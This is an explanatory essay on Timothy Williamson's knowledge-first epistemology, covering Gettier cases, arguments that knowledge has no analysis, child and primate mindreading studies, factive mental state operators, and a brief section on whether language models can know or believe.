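# Knowledge as an unanalysable factive mental state, and belief defined from it

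## The usual order of explanation and its reversal

In the second half of the twentieth century, most English-language epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, explained knowledge in terms of belief. On their view, a person who knows something has a true belief that also meets some further condition, which separates knowledge from a lucky guess. In the 1990s Timothy Williamson proposed the opposite order. He treats knowing as basic, doubts that it can be defined in simpler terms, and uses it to explain what belief is. Philosophers call this the knowledge-first approach.

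### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what someone says or thinks when they say or think that something is so. If Anna says in English that it is raining and Bruno says so in Italian, they use different sentences but express the same proposition, which is true if it is raining and false otherwise.

A propositional attitude is a relation between a person and a proposition. Anna may believe, hope, fear or know that it is raining, and these are different attitudes to the same proposition. To know the proposition that it is cold, in the sense that matters here, is to know that it is cold. This takes more than being acquainted with the proposition. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, points out that someone who merely wonders whether it is cold is already acquainted with that proposition.

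An attitude is factive if one can have it only to true propositions. Knowing is factive, but believing is not. *Knowledge and belief* (Williamson 2015) gives the example of people who once believed that the earth was flat. They never knew it, because the earth was not flat, though they also falsely believed that they knew it.

An attitude is stative if it is a state rather than a process. Anna can know all afternoon that the shop shuts at six, even while she thinks about something else. Forgetting is also factive, since Anna can forget that the shop shuts at six only if it does, but forgetting is a process. English grammar reflects the difference, since we can say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes" but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes."

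### Knowledge as justified true belief

The best-known version of the belief-first view is a definition with three conditions. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, stated it in order to attack it. A person S knows that P if and only if:

- P is true,
- S believes that P, and
- S is justified in believing that P.

The third condition is meant to exclude luck. Suppose Larry believes that the name of California's capital begins with "S", but only because he irrationally takes the capital to be San Francisco. The capital is Sacramento, so his belief about the letter is true. He still does not know it, and on this definition that is because he had no good reason for the belief.

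Gettier described a man who has good reason for a true belief but still lacks knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers from this strong evidence that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is therefore true and justified, but it is not knowledge, because he relied on Jones's coins when his own make the belief true.

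The case rests on two assumptions, which Gettier set out beforehand. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is in believing that Jones will get the job. The second is that a person who is justified in believing one thing and deduces another from it is also justified in believing the conclusion. A defender of the definition could deny the first assumption and insist that real justification guarantees truth, but the separate requirement that P be true would then be redundant.

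Most philosophers accepted the counterexample and tried to repair the definition. Ichikawa and Jenkins (2015) recount several attempts in *On Putting Knowledge ‘First’*. One repair required that the believer not infer the belief from any falsehood. Others replaced justification with a causal link between the belief and the fact, or with a reliable method of forming the belief. All of them still explained knowledge in terms of belief. Gettier had refuted one such definition, but his case alone doesn't settle whether a better one exists, so Williamson needs further arguments to conclude that there probably isn't one.

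The "usual" order may also be more recent than is commonly thought. In a retrospective chapter, *Where Did It Come From?* (2022, in print 2024), Williamson calls it a legend that justified true belief was the standard account from Plato to Gettier. He says Plato considered such a definition but did not endorse it. The two modern philosophers Gettier cited, Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer, wrote of "adequate evidence" and "the right to be sure" rather than justification. Ichikawa and Jenkins note that the now familiar wording in terms of justification owes much to Gettier's own paper.

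### Williamson's two claims

The theory dates from Williamson's 1995 paper "Is Knowing a State of Mind?", which grew into the first two chapters of *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). In his retrospective, Williamson recalls a talk on the material in New Mexico in 1994. One philosophy professor said he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right. A professor of English thought it obvious that knowing was a mental state and could not see why the claim was controversial.

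Williamson claims that knowing is "the most general factive stative attitude". Such attitudes include seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained yesterday. According to Williamson, anyone who has one of these attitudes to a proposition thereby knows that proposition. He also holds that knowing is entirely a state of mind. He rejects the standard view, which divides knowing into a mental part, belief, and a part from outside the mind, truth.

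Williamson claims that "to believe p is to treat p as if one knew p". Someone who believes that the shop shuts at six will leave home at half past five, as someone who knew it would. Both use the proposition as a premise in working out what to do. Williamson offers this as a rough connection and says that an exact definition is too much to expect. On this view, mere belief, which is believing without knowing, is "a kind of botched knowing".

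A critic could accept Williamson's account of knowing and still reject the as-if account of belief, because the account of knowing makes no essential mention of believing. Williamson thinks that whoever knows something also believes it, or at least that this is a good working hypothesis, but he denies that this must be because belief is an ingredient of knowledge. Similarly, everything crimson is red, but nobody learns what crimson is by adding something to red.

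### Cook Wilson and Prichard

John Cook Wilson (1849–1915), professor of logic at Oxford from 1889, and his pupil H. A. Prichard both held that knowing is a state of mind, and denied that anyone could construct it out of other elements. They also seem to have held that a person who knows something does not believe it. Longworth (2024), in *Oxford Realism*, connects this claim with what they meant by believing, which was holding something true on evidence while recognising that the evidence does not settle the matter. A person who knows is not in that position. Longworth doubts that either man clearly committed himself to the claim, since Prichard compared knowing and believing to desiring and feeling, which a person can do at the same time.

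Williamson keeps the claim that knowing is a state of mind but rejects the claim that knowing excludes believing. Suppose a friend tells you that the train is late. Whether you then know it depends partly on whether your friend knew it, but whether you believe it does not. If knowing ruled out believing, your friend's knowledge could affect whether you believed it. Williamson also rejects Prichard's view that a person can always find out by reflection whether they know or merely believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Cook Wilson* (2009) counts Williamson among the philosophers whose writings still show Cook Wilson's influence. Williamson remembers reading an excerpt as a student in 1974 and finding it eccentric and dogmatic.

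### Three kinds of priority

"Knowledge first" can mean different things, and an argument for one may have no bearing on the others. Ichikawa and Jenkins divide the possible claims into those about how people think and talk about knowledge and those about knowledge itself. It helps to treat explanation separately too, which gives three kinds of priority: of concepts, of states and of explanation.

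Whether the concept of knowledge is prior to the concept of belief is a question about how humans think, so psychology bears directly on it. The question includes whether the thought that Mary knows something contains the thought that she believes it, and whether children learn to think about knowledge before belief. The evidence that Williamson reviews suggests that children attribute knowledge and ignorance to others before they can attribute true belief and error, and that other primates can attribute only knowledge and ignorance.

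Priority of states concerns what knowing consists in. On the traditional view, Mary knows something partly in virtue of believing it, so her belief is a component of her knowledge. Knowledge-first philosophers deny this. They can make the moderate claim that knowledge is more basic than belief or justification. Ichikawa and Jenkins see little to recommend the stronger claim that knowledge is among the most basic features of reality, alongside whatever physics describes.

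Priority of explanation concerns which notion a theory should start from when it explains other things, such as action, evidence, assertion and belief. A review of Aidan McGlynn's *Knowledge First?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls knowledge, in the role this approach gives it, an "unexplained explainer". Williamson (2014), in *Knowledge First*, compares knowing with doing and believing with trying. We understand what it is to try to open a jar by reference to opening one. In the same way, he suggests, perception and memory have the function of producing knowledge, and belief is what they produce whether or not all goes well. Knowledge could have this kind of priority even if it had parts. A clock has parts, and we still explain what a stopped clock is by reference to a working one.

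Ichikawa and Jenkins find no obvious way to infer the structure of states from the structure of concepts, and their examples are persuasive. The concept *Carrie's favourite property* is complex, but the property Carrie likes best may be simple. The concept *water* may be simple, although water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Doctors detect the measles virus by detecting antibodies, which are not part of the virus. So even if people could recognise knowledge only by first recognising belief, belief might not be a component of knowledge. Nor does the order in which children acquire the concepts establish the make-up of the states. Williamson also distinguishes concepts from states, but thinks that a mismatch between them in the case of knowing would be a bizarre coincidence. This is a reason to expect them to match, but it does not show that they do.

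### Language models and probes

Williamson developed his theory with people in mind, but not only people. In the retrospective he recalls recognising that young children, non-human animals and "perhaps robots with AI" can know truths. The question of whether artificial systems can know truths now arises most sharply for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. It produces sentences and whole documents by choosing a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers, often many billions. Developers set the weights by training, in which they run the model on an enormous body of text, compare its predictions with the words that come next, and adjust the weights a little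 each time to improve the predictions. They then usually train the model further to act as an assistant, using examples of helpful answers and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly.

The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but its internal activity changes with each text. The model computes long lists of intermediate numbers, layer by layer, before making a prediction. Researchers can record these numbers and look for information in them, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a particular piece of information. A researcher might record the activity produced by thousands of true and false statements and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also succeeds on statements outside its training set, the activity carries information that correlates with truth, at least for statements of that sort. This result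 does not show whether the model uses that information.

It is harder to say whether such a system believes anything. A model will write that the earth is flat in a story about a flat earth and that it is round in a geography lesson, so its sentences alone do not show what, if anything, it believes. If belief is part of knowledge, one has to show that a model has beliefs before crediting it with knowledge. If belief is not part of knowledge, one could instead try to establish directly that a model knows, say, that Paris is the capital of France, and work out from there what it believes.

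The doubts about belief would still matter after the reversal. If whoever knows also believes, as Williamson supposes, then a proof that models believe nothing would also prove that they know nothing. The order of explanation instead affects where an inquiry may begin. For that purpose, the priority of states and of explanation matters much more than the priority of concepts, since the order in which children learn to think about knowledge and belief tells us little about what goes on inside a language model.

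## Why knowledge may have no definition

Gettier refuted one definition of knowledge. Williamson thinks that other definitions of the same type will fail too, however many conditions philosophers add. A definition of this type, which he calls a standard analysis, breaks the concept of knowing into simpler concepts, always including truth and usually including belief. He gives four arguments against standard analyses. They vary in strength, and none rules out a definition altogether.

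### Truth as part of a mental concept

The most ambitious argument is about concepts, the ways of thinking that people use when they think, for example, that Mary knows the answer. Williamson reasons as follows:

1. Any standard analysis equates the concept *knows* with a compound concept that contains the concept *true*.
2. The concept *true* is not mental, because it makes no reference to anyone who has a mind.
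3. A compound concept is mental only if all its parts are mental.
4. The compound concept in the analysis is therefore not mental.
5. The concept *knows* is mental.
6. The two concepts are therefore different, and the analysis is wrong.

Williamson illustrates step 3, which may look too strict, with the concept *is sad and such that gold is the element with atomic number 79*. Gold could not have been any other element, so this concept applies to exactly the people who are sad. But half of it is about chemistry, so it is not mental in his strict sense, which he also calls "purely mental". He makes an exception for whatever a person thinks about, so the concept *believes that there are numbers* can be purely mental even if the concept *number* is not. This exception does not help the analyses, because "true" in "true belief" describes the belief and is not part of what the person believes.

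The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them, and step 5 is the obvious candidate. In *Can the Concept of Knowledge Be Analysed?* (2009), Quassim Cassam questioned whether *knows* is a mental concept in the sense the argument needs. In the strict sense, a mental concept has no non-mental parts. Anyone who thinks that truth, which is not mental, is part of the concept of knowing will therefore deny step 5, and insisting on the step assumes the point at issue. The everyday sense of "mental" is looser, but it makes step 3 doubtful. Homesickness is a state of mind in this sense, yet a natural definition of it would refer partly to absence from home.

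Williamson has independent support for step 5. People learn what "mental" means from examples, and knowing so closely resembles the standard examples that he thinks we should count it as mental until someone gives a good reason not to. Whether there is such a reason is a large question, and until someone settles it, the argument shows only that *knows* cannot both be purely mental and have a standard analysis. Williamson concludes that it has no standard analysis, but a philosopher who was more confident of an analysis could instead deny that *knows* is purely mental.

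Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that *knows* is a different concept from any compound containing *true*. Different concepts can apply to exactly the same cases, as *sad* and its chemical variant do. Williamson accepts this, but asks what reason we would still have to expect a complex formula to match knowing in every case. The argument also does not apply to definitions built entirely from mental concepts.

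### Sixty years of failed definitions

The record of attempts to define knowledge since 1963 gives a reason not to expect a definition. *How Believing Can Fail to Be Knowing* (Ramachandran 2006) goes through cases that show how the definitions grew.

In cases like Gettier's, the belief rests on a false belief, as Smith's rested on the belief that Jones would get the job. A philosopher can exclude these cases by requiring that knowledge not rest on any false belief.

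In another case, a driver crosses a region full of papier-mâché barns that look real from the road. By chance she stops in front of the only real barn and believes that there is a barn in front of her. Ramachandran finds it intuitive that she does not know this. But she has never thought about fake barns, so it is hard to find a false belief that hers rests on. The requirement must therefore also cover things she merely takes for granted, such as the absence of fakes.

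Suppose a woman with a lottery ticket believes, because of the odds, that she will not win. She is right, and she has assumed nothing false, but she does not seem to know it. One remedy, from Robert Nozick, is to require that a person who knows something would not have believed it if it had been false. But suppose another woman has long believed, from national statistics, that someone in her office is gay, and a colleague then tells her that he is. She now knows it, although she would have believed it even if it had been false. Ramachandran therefore requires that she have substantial reasons for her belief that she would have lacked if it had been false.

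Williamson says that if his view is correct, we should expect this pattern of increasingly complex analyses meeting increasingly complex counterexamples. He is right, but we would see much the same pattern if a correct definition existed and was just long and hard to find. Disagreement about the test cases could also produce it. In one case Ramachandran mentions, a reader learns from a newspaper that a dictator has died, but misses the denials that the army soon forces the papers to print. He reports that people disagree about whether this reader knows that the dictator is dead. The pattern makes it less likely that a correct standard analysis exists, but doesn't rule one out.

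Williamson adds that a very long definition would be puzzling even if it had no counterexamples. The difference between knowing and not knowing matters to people, and it is hard to see why they should care so much about an "ad hoc sprawl" of conditions. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because ownership matters to people too, and lawyers need long lists of conditions to say who owns what.

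Shorter definitions tend instead to be circular, which is how they avoid counterexamples. Nagel (2011, in print 2013), in *Knowledge as a mental state*, points out that some of them require a knower's belief to be "well-founded" or to come from a competence. It is hard to explain either term without mentioning knowledge, or at least knowing how to do something.

### Red and coloured, parent and ancestor

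A definition of knowledge can still seem worth looking for because, if knowing requires a true belief, there should be something that knowledge has and a merely true belief lacks. A philosopher would then only need to identify that ingredient and add it to true belief.

Williamson calls it a fallacy to infer that a necessary condition must be one of several simpler conditions that are together sufficient. Being coloured is necessary for being red, but nobody can say what to add to being coloured to get red without using the notion of red again. Adding "is red" makes "is coloured" redundant, and adding "is red if coloured" is no better.

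His other example, which is a more useful comparison for the knowledge-first approach, involves family relations. Every parent is an ancestor, but nobody would define a parent as an ancestor who meets some further condition. Instead, an ancestor of Anna is defined as someone connected to her by a chain of parents. A parent is then automatically an ancestor, because a single link counts as a chain. If believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it, then people may believe what they know for a similar reason, and belief need not be an ingredient of knowledge.

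A third case shows that a necessary condition may have little to do with the concept. If the author of a letter and the man next door are the same person, the author weighs no more than the man next door. Yet someone could understand what it is to be the same person without having any concept of weight. The condition follows from the general principle that whatever is true of a thing is true of it however it is described.

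These examples remove a reason for expecting a definition, but they do not show that knowledge is like red. Some concepts do divide into parts that can be stated without mentioning the concept. A bachelor, for example, is an unmarried man. Homicide is a closer model for the standard view of knowledge. Nagel describes it, on that view, as combining a mental part, the intention to kill, with a non-mental part, an actual death.

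### Words without definitions

Williamson's fourth argument begins with the point that not every concept can be defined in more basic terms, since the chain of definitions would never end. Attempts to define *means* and *causes* have led to the same series of counterexamples and repairs as attempts to define *knows*. "Bachelor" can be defined as "unmarried man", but Williamson calls it "a peculiarity, not a prototype". In many fragments of English, no one could state a non-circular condition for knowing, and he asks why the whole of English without "know" and related words should be different.

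Philosophers once had a deeper reason to look for analyses. Bertrand Russell held that we can understand a proposition only if we are acquainted with all its parts, and he set a very demanding standard for acquaintance. On that view, ordinary statements must break down into much simpler elements, which philosophers find by analysis. Few philosophers still hold the view, but many continued to look for analyses. In his later *Knowledge First*, Williamson adds that, on current evidence from language, people appear to understand few if any words through complex definitions.

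This makes it unlikely that people carry a definition of knowledge in their heads. The regress argument alone does not support even this conclusion, because it shows only that some concepts lack definitions, not that *knows* is one of them. People can also understand a word without knowing the nature of what it stands for. Someone can understand "gold" without having heard of atomic numbers, even though gold is the element with atomic number 79. So a philosopher could accept everything Williamson says about words and still hope to find out what knowing consists in.

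### Is a circular account worth having?

Ramachandran accepts that knowledge may have no definition in more basic terms, but he thinks the conditions are still worth stating. According to him, a person S knows that p if:

- p is true,
- S believes that p,
- S is not irrational in meeting these conditions, or in how she meets them,
- S's belief does not rest significantly on any false belief or presumption, and
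- S has a significant body of reasons for the belief that she would not have if p were not true.

He concedes that the list may be circular, because perhaps nobody can fully understand what believing is, or what it is for one belief to rest on another, except by contrast with knowing. He defends the list because it explains how a belief can fail to be knowledge. The last condition already guarantees that p is true, which leaves three kinds of failure: the believer is irrational, the belief rests on a falsehood, or the reasons do not depend on the fact. He objects that Williamson, who has no such list, cannot rule out cases in which a person fails to know something and there is no explanation of why.

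Williamson can accept much of this. He says that the lack of an analysis does not prevent "reflective understanding" of the concept, and a circular list might contribute to it. He can also explain particular failures without a general formula, just as a doctor who cannot define health can still say that a patient is unhealthy because of an infected lung. But he cannot guarantee that the list of possible failures is complete. Ramachandran can guarantee this only if his five conditions fit every case, and the record of earlier proposals is a reason to doubt that they do.

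Ramachandran's own amendment adds to the doubt. Suppose a woman at work knows that her laptop is at home, and knows that if it is at home then nobody has stolen it in the last half hour. Ramachandran thinks she does not know that nobody has stolen it, and the last condition gives this result. She would have had different reasons for her belief about where the laptop was if she had left it somewhere else, but the same reasons for thinking it safe if a thief had just taken it. But people gain a great deal of knowledge by inference, and the condition would exclude too much of it. He therefore adds that a person can also know what follows from things she knows, provided that her beliefs in those things do not already rest on the conclusion.

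This addition makes the account resemble the definition of an ancestor, because some knowledge now comes from other knowledge. It also weakens the explanation Ramachandran wanted, because a person who fails one of the five conditions may still know the conclusion if she reached it by an acceptable inference. He admits that the possible failures may be harder to work out from the revised account, but he thinks it can be done.

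### From the concept to the state

The arguments so far mostly concern the concept of knowing. To draw a conclusion about the state itself, we need to know when two concepts are concepts of the same state. Williamson assumes that two states are identical if, necessarily, whoever is in either is in the other. Having a gold tooth and having a tooth made of the element with atomic number 79 are therefore the same state, although the concepts differ.

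This assumption creates a difficulty for the argument about mental concepts. Suppose that some long formula containing "true" matched knowing in every possible case. The formula and *knows* would then be two concepts of one state, just as *sad* and its chemical variant are. To rule this out, one would have to show that no such formula exists, and the evidence for that is the history of failed attempts to find one. The alternative is to claim that a state has parts only if our concept of it does, which is implausible for the reasons Ichikawa and Jenkins gave. In *Is Knowing a State of Mind?* (2009), Elizabeth Fricker likewise objected that the lack of an analysis of "know" does not show that knowing is purely a state of mind.

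Williamson's reply that such a match would be a bizarre coincidence works only if nothing would explain it. If knowing consisted of having a true belief with certain further features, that would explain the match, just as chemistry explains why "gold" and "element 79" apply to the same things.

### Which idea comes first

The arguments so far rely on reflection, but experiments can also test the structure of the concept of knowledge. If the thought that Mary knows something contained the thought that she believes it, nobody should be able to think about knowledge before they can think about belief. Nagel argues that children can think about knowledge first.

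She describes an experiment in which Hogrefe, Wimmer and Perner (1986) gave pairs of children a domino box containing dominoes. One child left the room, and the other watched someone replace the dominoes with an unexpected object. The researchers then asked the second child whether the absent child knew what was in the box now, and what the absent child would say was in it. The first question is about knowledge, while the second requires the child to recognise a false belief.

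| Age | Correct about whether the absent child knows | Correct about what the absent child will say |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 6% |
| 4 | 81% | 44% |
| 5 | 88% | 76% |

The gap is largest at four, but a child who guesses will be right half the time about whether the other child knows, and much less often about what the other child will say. Nagel replies that young children still have trouble with false beliefs when they only have to choose between two pictures, and she cites a meta-analysis by Wellman and Liu in support. The three-year-olds did worse than guessing even when asked whether the other child knew. That fits other studies in which young children credit people with too much knowledge.

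Children's speech offers similar evidence. Nagel cites Bartsch and Wellman, who examined more than 200,000 remarks by English-speaking children aged six or younger. When the children made claims about what someone knew or thought, the main verb was "know" in 70% of cases and "think" in 26%.

*Knowledge before Belief* (Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, 2021) extends the case to infants and other primates. In one study it reviews, six-month-olds watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two objects. If the person could see both, the infants expected her to keep choosing the same one, as if she preferred it. If a screen hid the other object from her, they did not expect this. The infants apparently took account of what she could know about.

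The chimpanzee studies use competition for food because a low-ranking chimpanzee will not challenge a dominant one. In the study by Hare, Call and Tomasello that Nagel describes, a subordinate watched people hide food while a dominant animal could or could not see the hiding place. The subordinate then got a short head start, so it could not just react to what the dominant did. It went for the food more readily when the dominant had not seen where the food was hidden. When the researchers replaced a dominant that had watched with one that had not, the subordinate stopped avoiding the food.

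Kaminski and colleagues later tested false belief with a similar method. Phillips and colleagues report that chimpanzees distinguished a competitor that had seen where the food ended up from one that had not, but treated a competitor with a false belief just like an ignorant one. In other trials, the onlooker had a true belief that was not knowledge. Someone took the food out of a container and put it back in the same place while the onlooker's view was blocked. Apes and monkeys failed to predict that the onlooker would look in the right place, although they did predict this when the onlooker had seen the whole process. This suggests that they were not just keeping track of true beliefs.

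A sceptic can say that the chimpanzees have learned a rule about behaviour, for example that dominant animals go for food they have recently seen. Nagel replies, using an argument from Fletcher and Carruthers, that an equally simple rule would let the chimpanzees pass the false-belief tests. The rule is that a competitor who was away when someone moved the food will go to where the food was before. If apes learn rules of this kind, it is hard to see why they would learn only the ones that match knowledge.

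### How secure the evidence is

The claim that apes grasp knowledge but not belief now looks too simple. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, reports that great apes passed a false-belief test by Krupenye and colleagues, which was based on where the apes looked in anticipation. Phillips and colleagues call the evidence mixed for both apes and infants. Some studies suggest that infants of 15 months or younger expect people to act on false beliefs, but several attempts to replicate such results have failed. The evidence on monkeys was clearer, since no study had found that they understand beliefs.

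*The Argument from Development* (Antilici 2024) is the most direct challenge to the developmental evidence. Children may fail a test because they lack the concept of belief, or because they cannot meet the test's other demands. When Siegal and Beattie asked three-year-olds where a girl would look *first* for her marble, and not just where she would look, most of them answered correctly. Children may take the usual question to mean where she must look to find it. With other simplifications, children of two and a half have succeeded, and several teams have repeated that result. The results in the table may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions are to understand.

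Antilici also points out that the argument needs the premise that children learn the parts of a concept before the whole. If children are born with both concepts, the two could appear together even if one is part of the other. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) answer the question in their title, *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, with "yes and no", depending on the type of knowledge.

A different criticism concerns what these tests measure. In *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?* (Cognition and Culture), Pierre Jacob discusses an earlier paper by Jonathan Phillips and Aaron Norby, which proposed that an animal can understand other minds if it can track what others know separately from what it knows itself. Phillips and Norby compared this to having one map for oneself and another, with some facts missing, for someone else.

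Jacob objects that much of the evidence is about ignorance, which is not a factive mental state. If Sally does not know that there is a banana in the box, she may believe something false about what is in it, have no view at all, or have made a lucky guess. A false belief is a non-factive state, and having no view may not be a mental state of any kind. A map with the banana missing does not represent Sally as ignorant either, because it contains nothing about her mind. Jacob adds that predicting what Sally will do also requires some idea of what she wants, and wanting is not factive.

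His main target is the claim that keeping track of knowledge is enough for understanding minds. Even if he is right, the claim about the order in which children acquire the concepts could still be true, because thinking that Sally does not know where the banana is already requires the concept of knowledge. But his criticism weakens the evidence from apes, because an animal might pass a test of whether it recognises ignorance in others without having that concept, merely by leaving a fact out when it predicts a rival's behaviour.

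On balance, the evidence suggests that children can handle questions about knowledge before questions about belief, at least in ordinary tests. This counts against the claim that the concept of knowing contains the concept of believing. It gives less support to Williamson's reverse claim, that we understand belief through knowledge. Phillips and colleagues say that the two abilities might be independent.

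The evidence has even less bearing on the state of knowing. Nagel notes that many primates can recognise members of their own species without having a concept of a mammal, even though all of them are mammals. Similarly, a child could recognise that someone knows something without having a concept of belief, even if knowing is a kind of believing.

Nagel nevertheless thinks that psychology supports the view that knowledge is a mental state in its own right, because people predict and explain one another's actions well by treating it as one. But her own comparison with everyday physics suggests caution. People tend to see a thrown ball as driven by a force stored inside it, and they still catch the ball even though there is no such force. Similarly, they could be good at predicting what people who know things will do and be wrong about what knowing is.

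## Knowing as the most general factive mental state

A theory that starts from knowing still needs a way to say what knowing is, even if knowing has no definition. Williamson identifies it by its relation to other mental states, as the attitude a person has to a proposition whenever she has any factive stative attitude to it, such as seeing or remembering that it is so.

He compares knowing with being coloured. Anything coloured has some more specific colour, such as red, green or a shade with no English name. Similarly, anyone who knows something knows it in some specific way, even if there is no verb for it. Someone who has forgotten how she learned the date of a battle still remembers the date. One could therefore say that to know something is to see it or remember it or so on, if the list stays open. But the list does not give the meaning of "know", because a person can understand "know"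 without having the concept of seeing, just as they can understand "coloured" without having the concept of green.

### The verbs that ascribe these states

To make the class of states more precise, Williamson describes the verbs that ascribe them. He calls such a verb a factive mental state operator, and it meets these conditions:

- It behaves grammatically as a verb.
- It typically takes an animate subject and an object made up of "that" and a sentence, as in "Anna knows that it is raining".
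- It entails the sentence after "that".
- It stands for a state and not a process.
- It ascribes an attitude to a proposition, so the subject must grasp that proposition.
- It is unanalysable, which means that no complex phrase built up from simpler meanings is synonymous with it.

Williamson does not offer this as a rigorous definition, but it is clear enough to apply to new verbs. "Guess" fails the third condition. "She guessed that he was guilty" often suggests that he was, but a speaker can cancel the suggestion, as in "I guessed incorrectly that he was guilty". Replacing "guessed" with "knew" makes that sentence contradictory.

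"Prove" fails the fourth condition, since a person can be in the middle of proving something. "Remember" can describe either retaining a fact or recalling it, and it is an operator only when it describes retaining. "She is remembering that there are infinitely many primes" can describe the process of recalling this fact, but it sounds wrong if it describes what she has retained since school.

The fifth condition excludes "is responsible for its being the case that". A mayor can be responsible for its being the case that the river contains a certain solvent even if she has never heard of the solvent, but she cannot know that the river contains it without having some concept of it.

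An operator may consist of more than one word. "She felt that the bone was broken" means roughly that she had a hunch, which may have been wrong. "She could feel that the bone was broken" means roughly that she knew it by touch, and it entails that the bone was broken. The word "could" does not have its usual meaning here, because being able to have a hunch that the bone was broken would not entail that it was. Williamson concludes that "could feel" has a single fused meaning and is an operator, although "feel" is not. "Could hear" works similarly. Someone who heard that the volcano was erupting may have been told by a neighbour, but someone who could hear that it was erupting heard the eruption itself.

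"Is right that" is a harder case, because it entails truth and describes a state rather than a process. *Factive verbs and factive mental states*, a post on the Brains blog, takes its solution from the linguists Pranav Anand and Valentine Hacquard. A report can be right that a governor took bribes, although it cannot know this. Because "is right that" applies so easily to documents, it does not ascribe a mental state. Grammar alone will not settle whether a computer program could be the right kind of subject for a mental state, because that is a question about minds.

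### Three principles and the word "schnow"

Williamson sums up the account in three principles. Here S is any subject, A any sentence and V any verb:

1. If V is a factive mental state operator, "S Vs that A" entails "A".
2. "Know" is a factive mental state operator.
3. If V is a factive mental state operator, "S Vs that A" entails "S knows that A".

He then proves that the second and third principles allow only one word to play the role of "know", apart from words logically equivalent to it. Suppose that someone invents a verb, "schnow", and tells us only that it obeys the same two principles. "Schnow" is then an operator, and every operator entails it. The proof has two steps:

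- "Know" is an operator, and every operator entails "schnow". So "S knows that A" entails "S schnows that A".
- "Schnow" is an operator, and every operator entails "know". So "S schnows that A" entails "S knows that A".

Whoever knows something therefore schnows it, and vice versa. The proof is valid, but it shows only that *at most* one state can have this role. One can prove in the same way that there is at most one largest whole number, although there is none. If two whole numbers were each at least as large as every whole number, each would be at least as large as the other, so they would be equal. Whether knowing has the role that Williamson gives it depends on whether the third principle is true, which the proof uses as a premise.

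The principles apply only to attitudes, and they would fail if they covered every mental state that guarantees a truth. Having a toothache guarantees that 5 + 7 = 12, because that is necessarily true, but someone can have a toothache without knowing that 5 + 7 = 12. Knowing is different because it is an attitude one can have to propositions of any kind, but only if they are true.

### Why "believes truly" has to stay out

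If "believes truly" were an operator, the third principle would imply that every true belief is knowledge. Logins (2021), in *Persistent burglars and knocks on doors*, gives the example of someone whose belief that the local phone book has exactly 20,547 entries is true only by luck, and so is not knowledge.

The unanalysability condition excludes "believes truly", because it is plainly a compound of "believes" and "truly". Logins compares it with "red sweater", which has parts that contribute to its meaning, whereas "cotton" does not. A single word coined for true belief would also be excluded, since it would be synonymous with "believes truly".

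Williamson gives a reason for the condition, though it may look as if he added it only to save the theory. He says that in a true belief the mental state is the believing, which does not guarantee truth. To entail knowing, the state itself must guarantee truth. This reason will not persuade someone who thinks that knowing is also a belief plus something from outside the mind. Such a critic would say that "know" should be excluded too, or else "believes truly" should be allowed.

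Language provides some independent evidence that the two differ. "Jones doesn't know that someone moved the ball" normally conveys that someone did move it, and so does the question "Does Jones know that someone moved the ball?" The question "Is Winters right that someone moved the block?" does not convey this. According to *Factive verbs and factive mental states*, Anand and Hacquard found that every mental-state predicate that entails truth behaves like "know" in this respect. Languages do not seem to have a simple mental verb that means only getting something right. They also do not seem to have verbs for attitudes that one can have only to falsehoods. Richard Holton, in *Facts, Factives, and Contrafactives* (2017), found no clear example of such a verb in English, French or German.

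These findings suggest that speakers treat factive attitudes as a natural group and true belief as something else. But the findings are about vocabulary, and a language could lack a word for a real state. According to the blog post, nobody has satisfactorily explained the pattern.

### What kind of account this is

Williamson's account does not require people who think that John knows it is raining to be thinking about operators and entailments. He compares "know" with the "is" of identity. Two principles fix the meaning of "is" in "Istanbul is Constantinople": everything is identical to itself, and whatever is true of a thing is true of anything identical to it. To think that Istanbul is Constantinople, someone only has to be disposed to reason in line with these principles, and she need not be able to state them. A philosopher who rejects one of them in a seminar still understands the word.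 The same is true of "know" and its three principles.

The account therefore characterises knowing without breaking it into parts. It also gives a simple explanation of why people care about knowing. They care about states that guarantee a match between mind and world, and knowing is the most general of these.

The account leaves out justification, causes and reliability, although all of them seem to affect whether a person knows. Williamson suggests that some states can be entered only in certain ways. Nobody can remember a party without the right kind of causal link to it, and having a proof of a theorem requires a particular justification. He admits that he has not carried out this strategy. A traditional definition is at least meant to identify which causes or justifications matter, but his account contains nothing so specific.

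### Seeing without knowing

A single operator that does not entail "know" would refute the third principle. Most of the proposed counterexamples involve perception. In *Does Perceiving Entail Knowing?*, Turri describes a friend who showed him two horizontal lines with arrowheads at their ends. Turri recognised what he took to be the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which such arrowheads make equal lines look unequal, and confidently answered that the bottom line was not longer, but it was. According to Turri, he saw that the bottom line was longer but did not believe it, so he did not know it.

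In Turri's second case, a psychologist tells a volunteer that she is injecting him with a powerful hallucinogen, but it is harmless saline. A giant mechanical rabbit then comes in beating a drum, and the volunteer reasonably concludes that there is no rabbit. Turri holds that the volunteer nevertheless sees that a giant mechanical rabbit is standing in front of him.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that whoever knows something believes it. Since Williamson treats this as a working hypothesis, Turri gives a second version with a weaker assumption. This version assumes only that, even if knowledge without belief is possible, a person cannot know something while both failing to believe it and reasonably believing the opposite. Both of his subjects are in that position.

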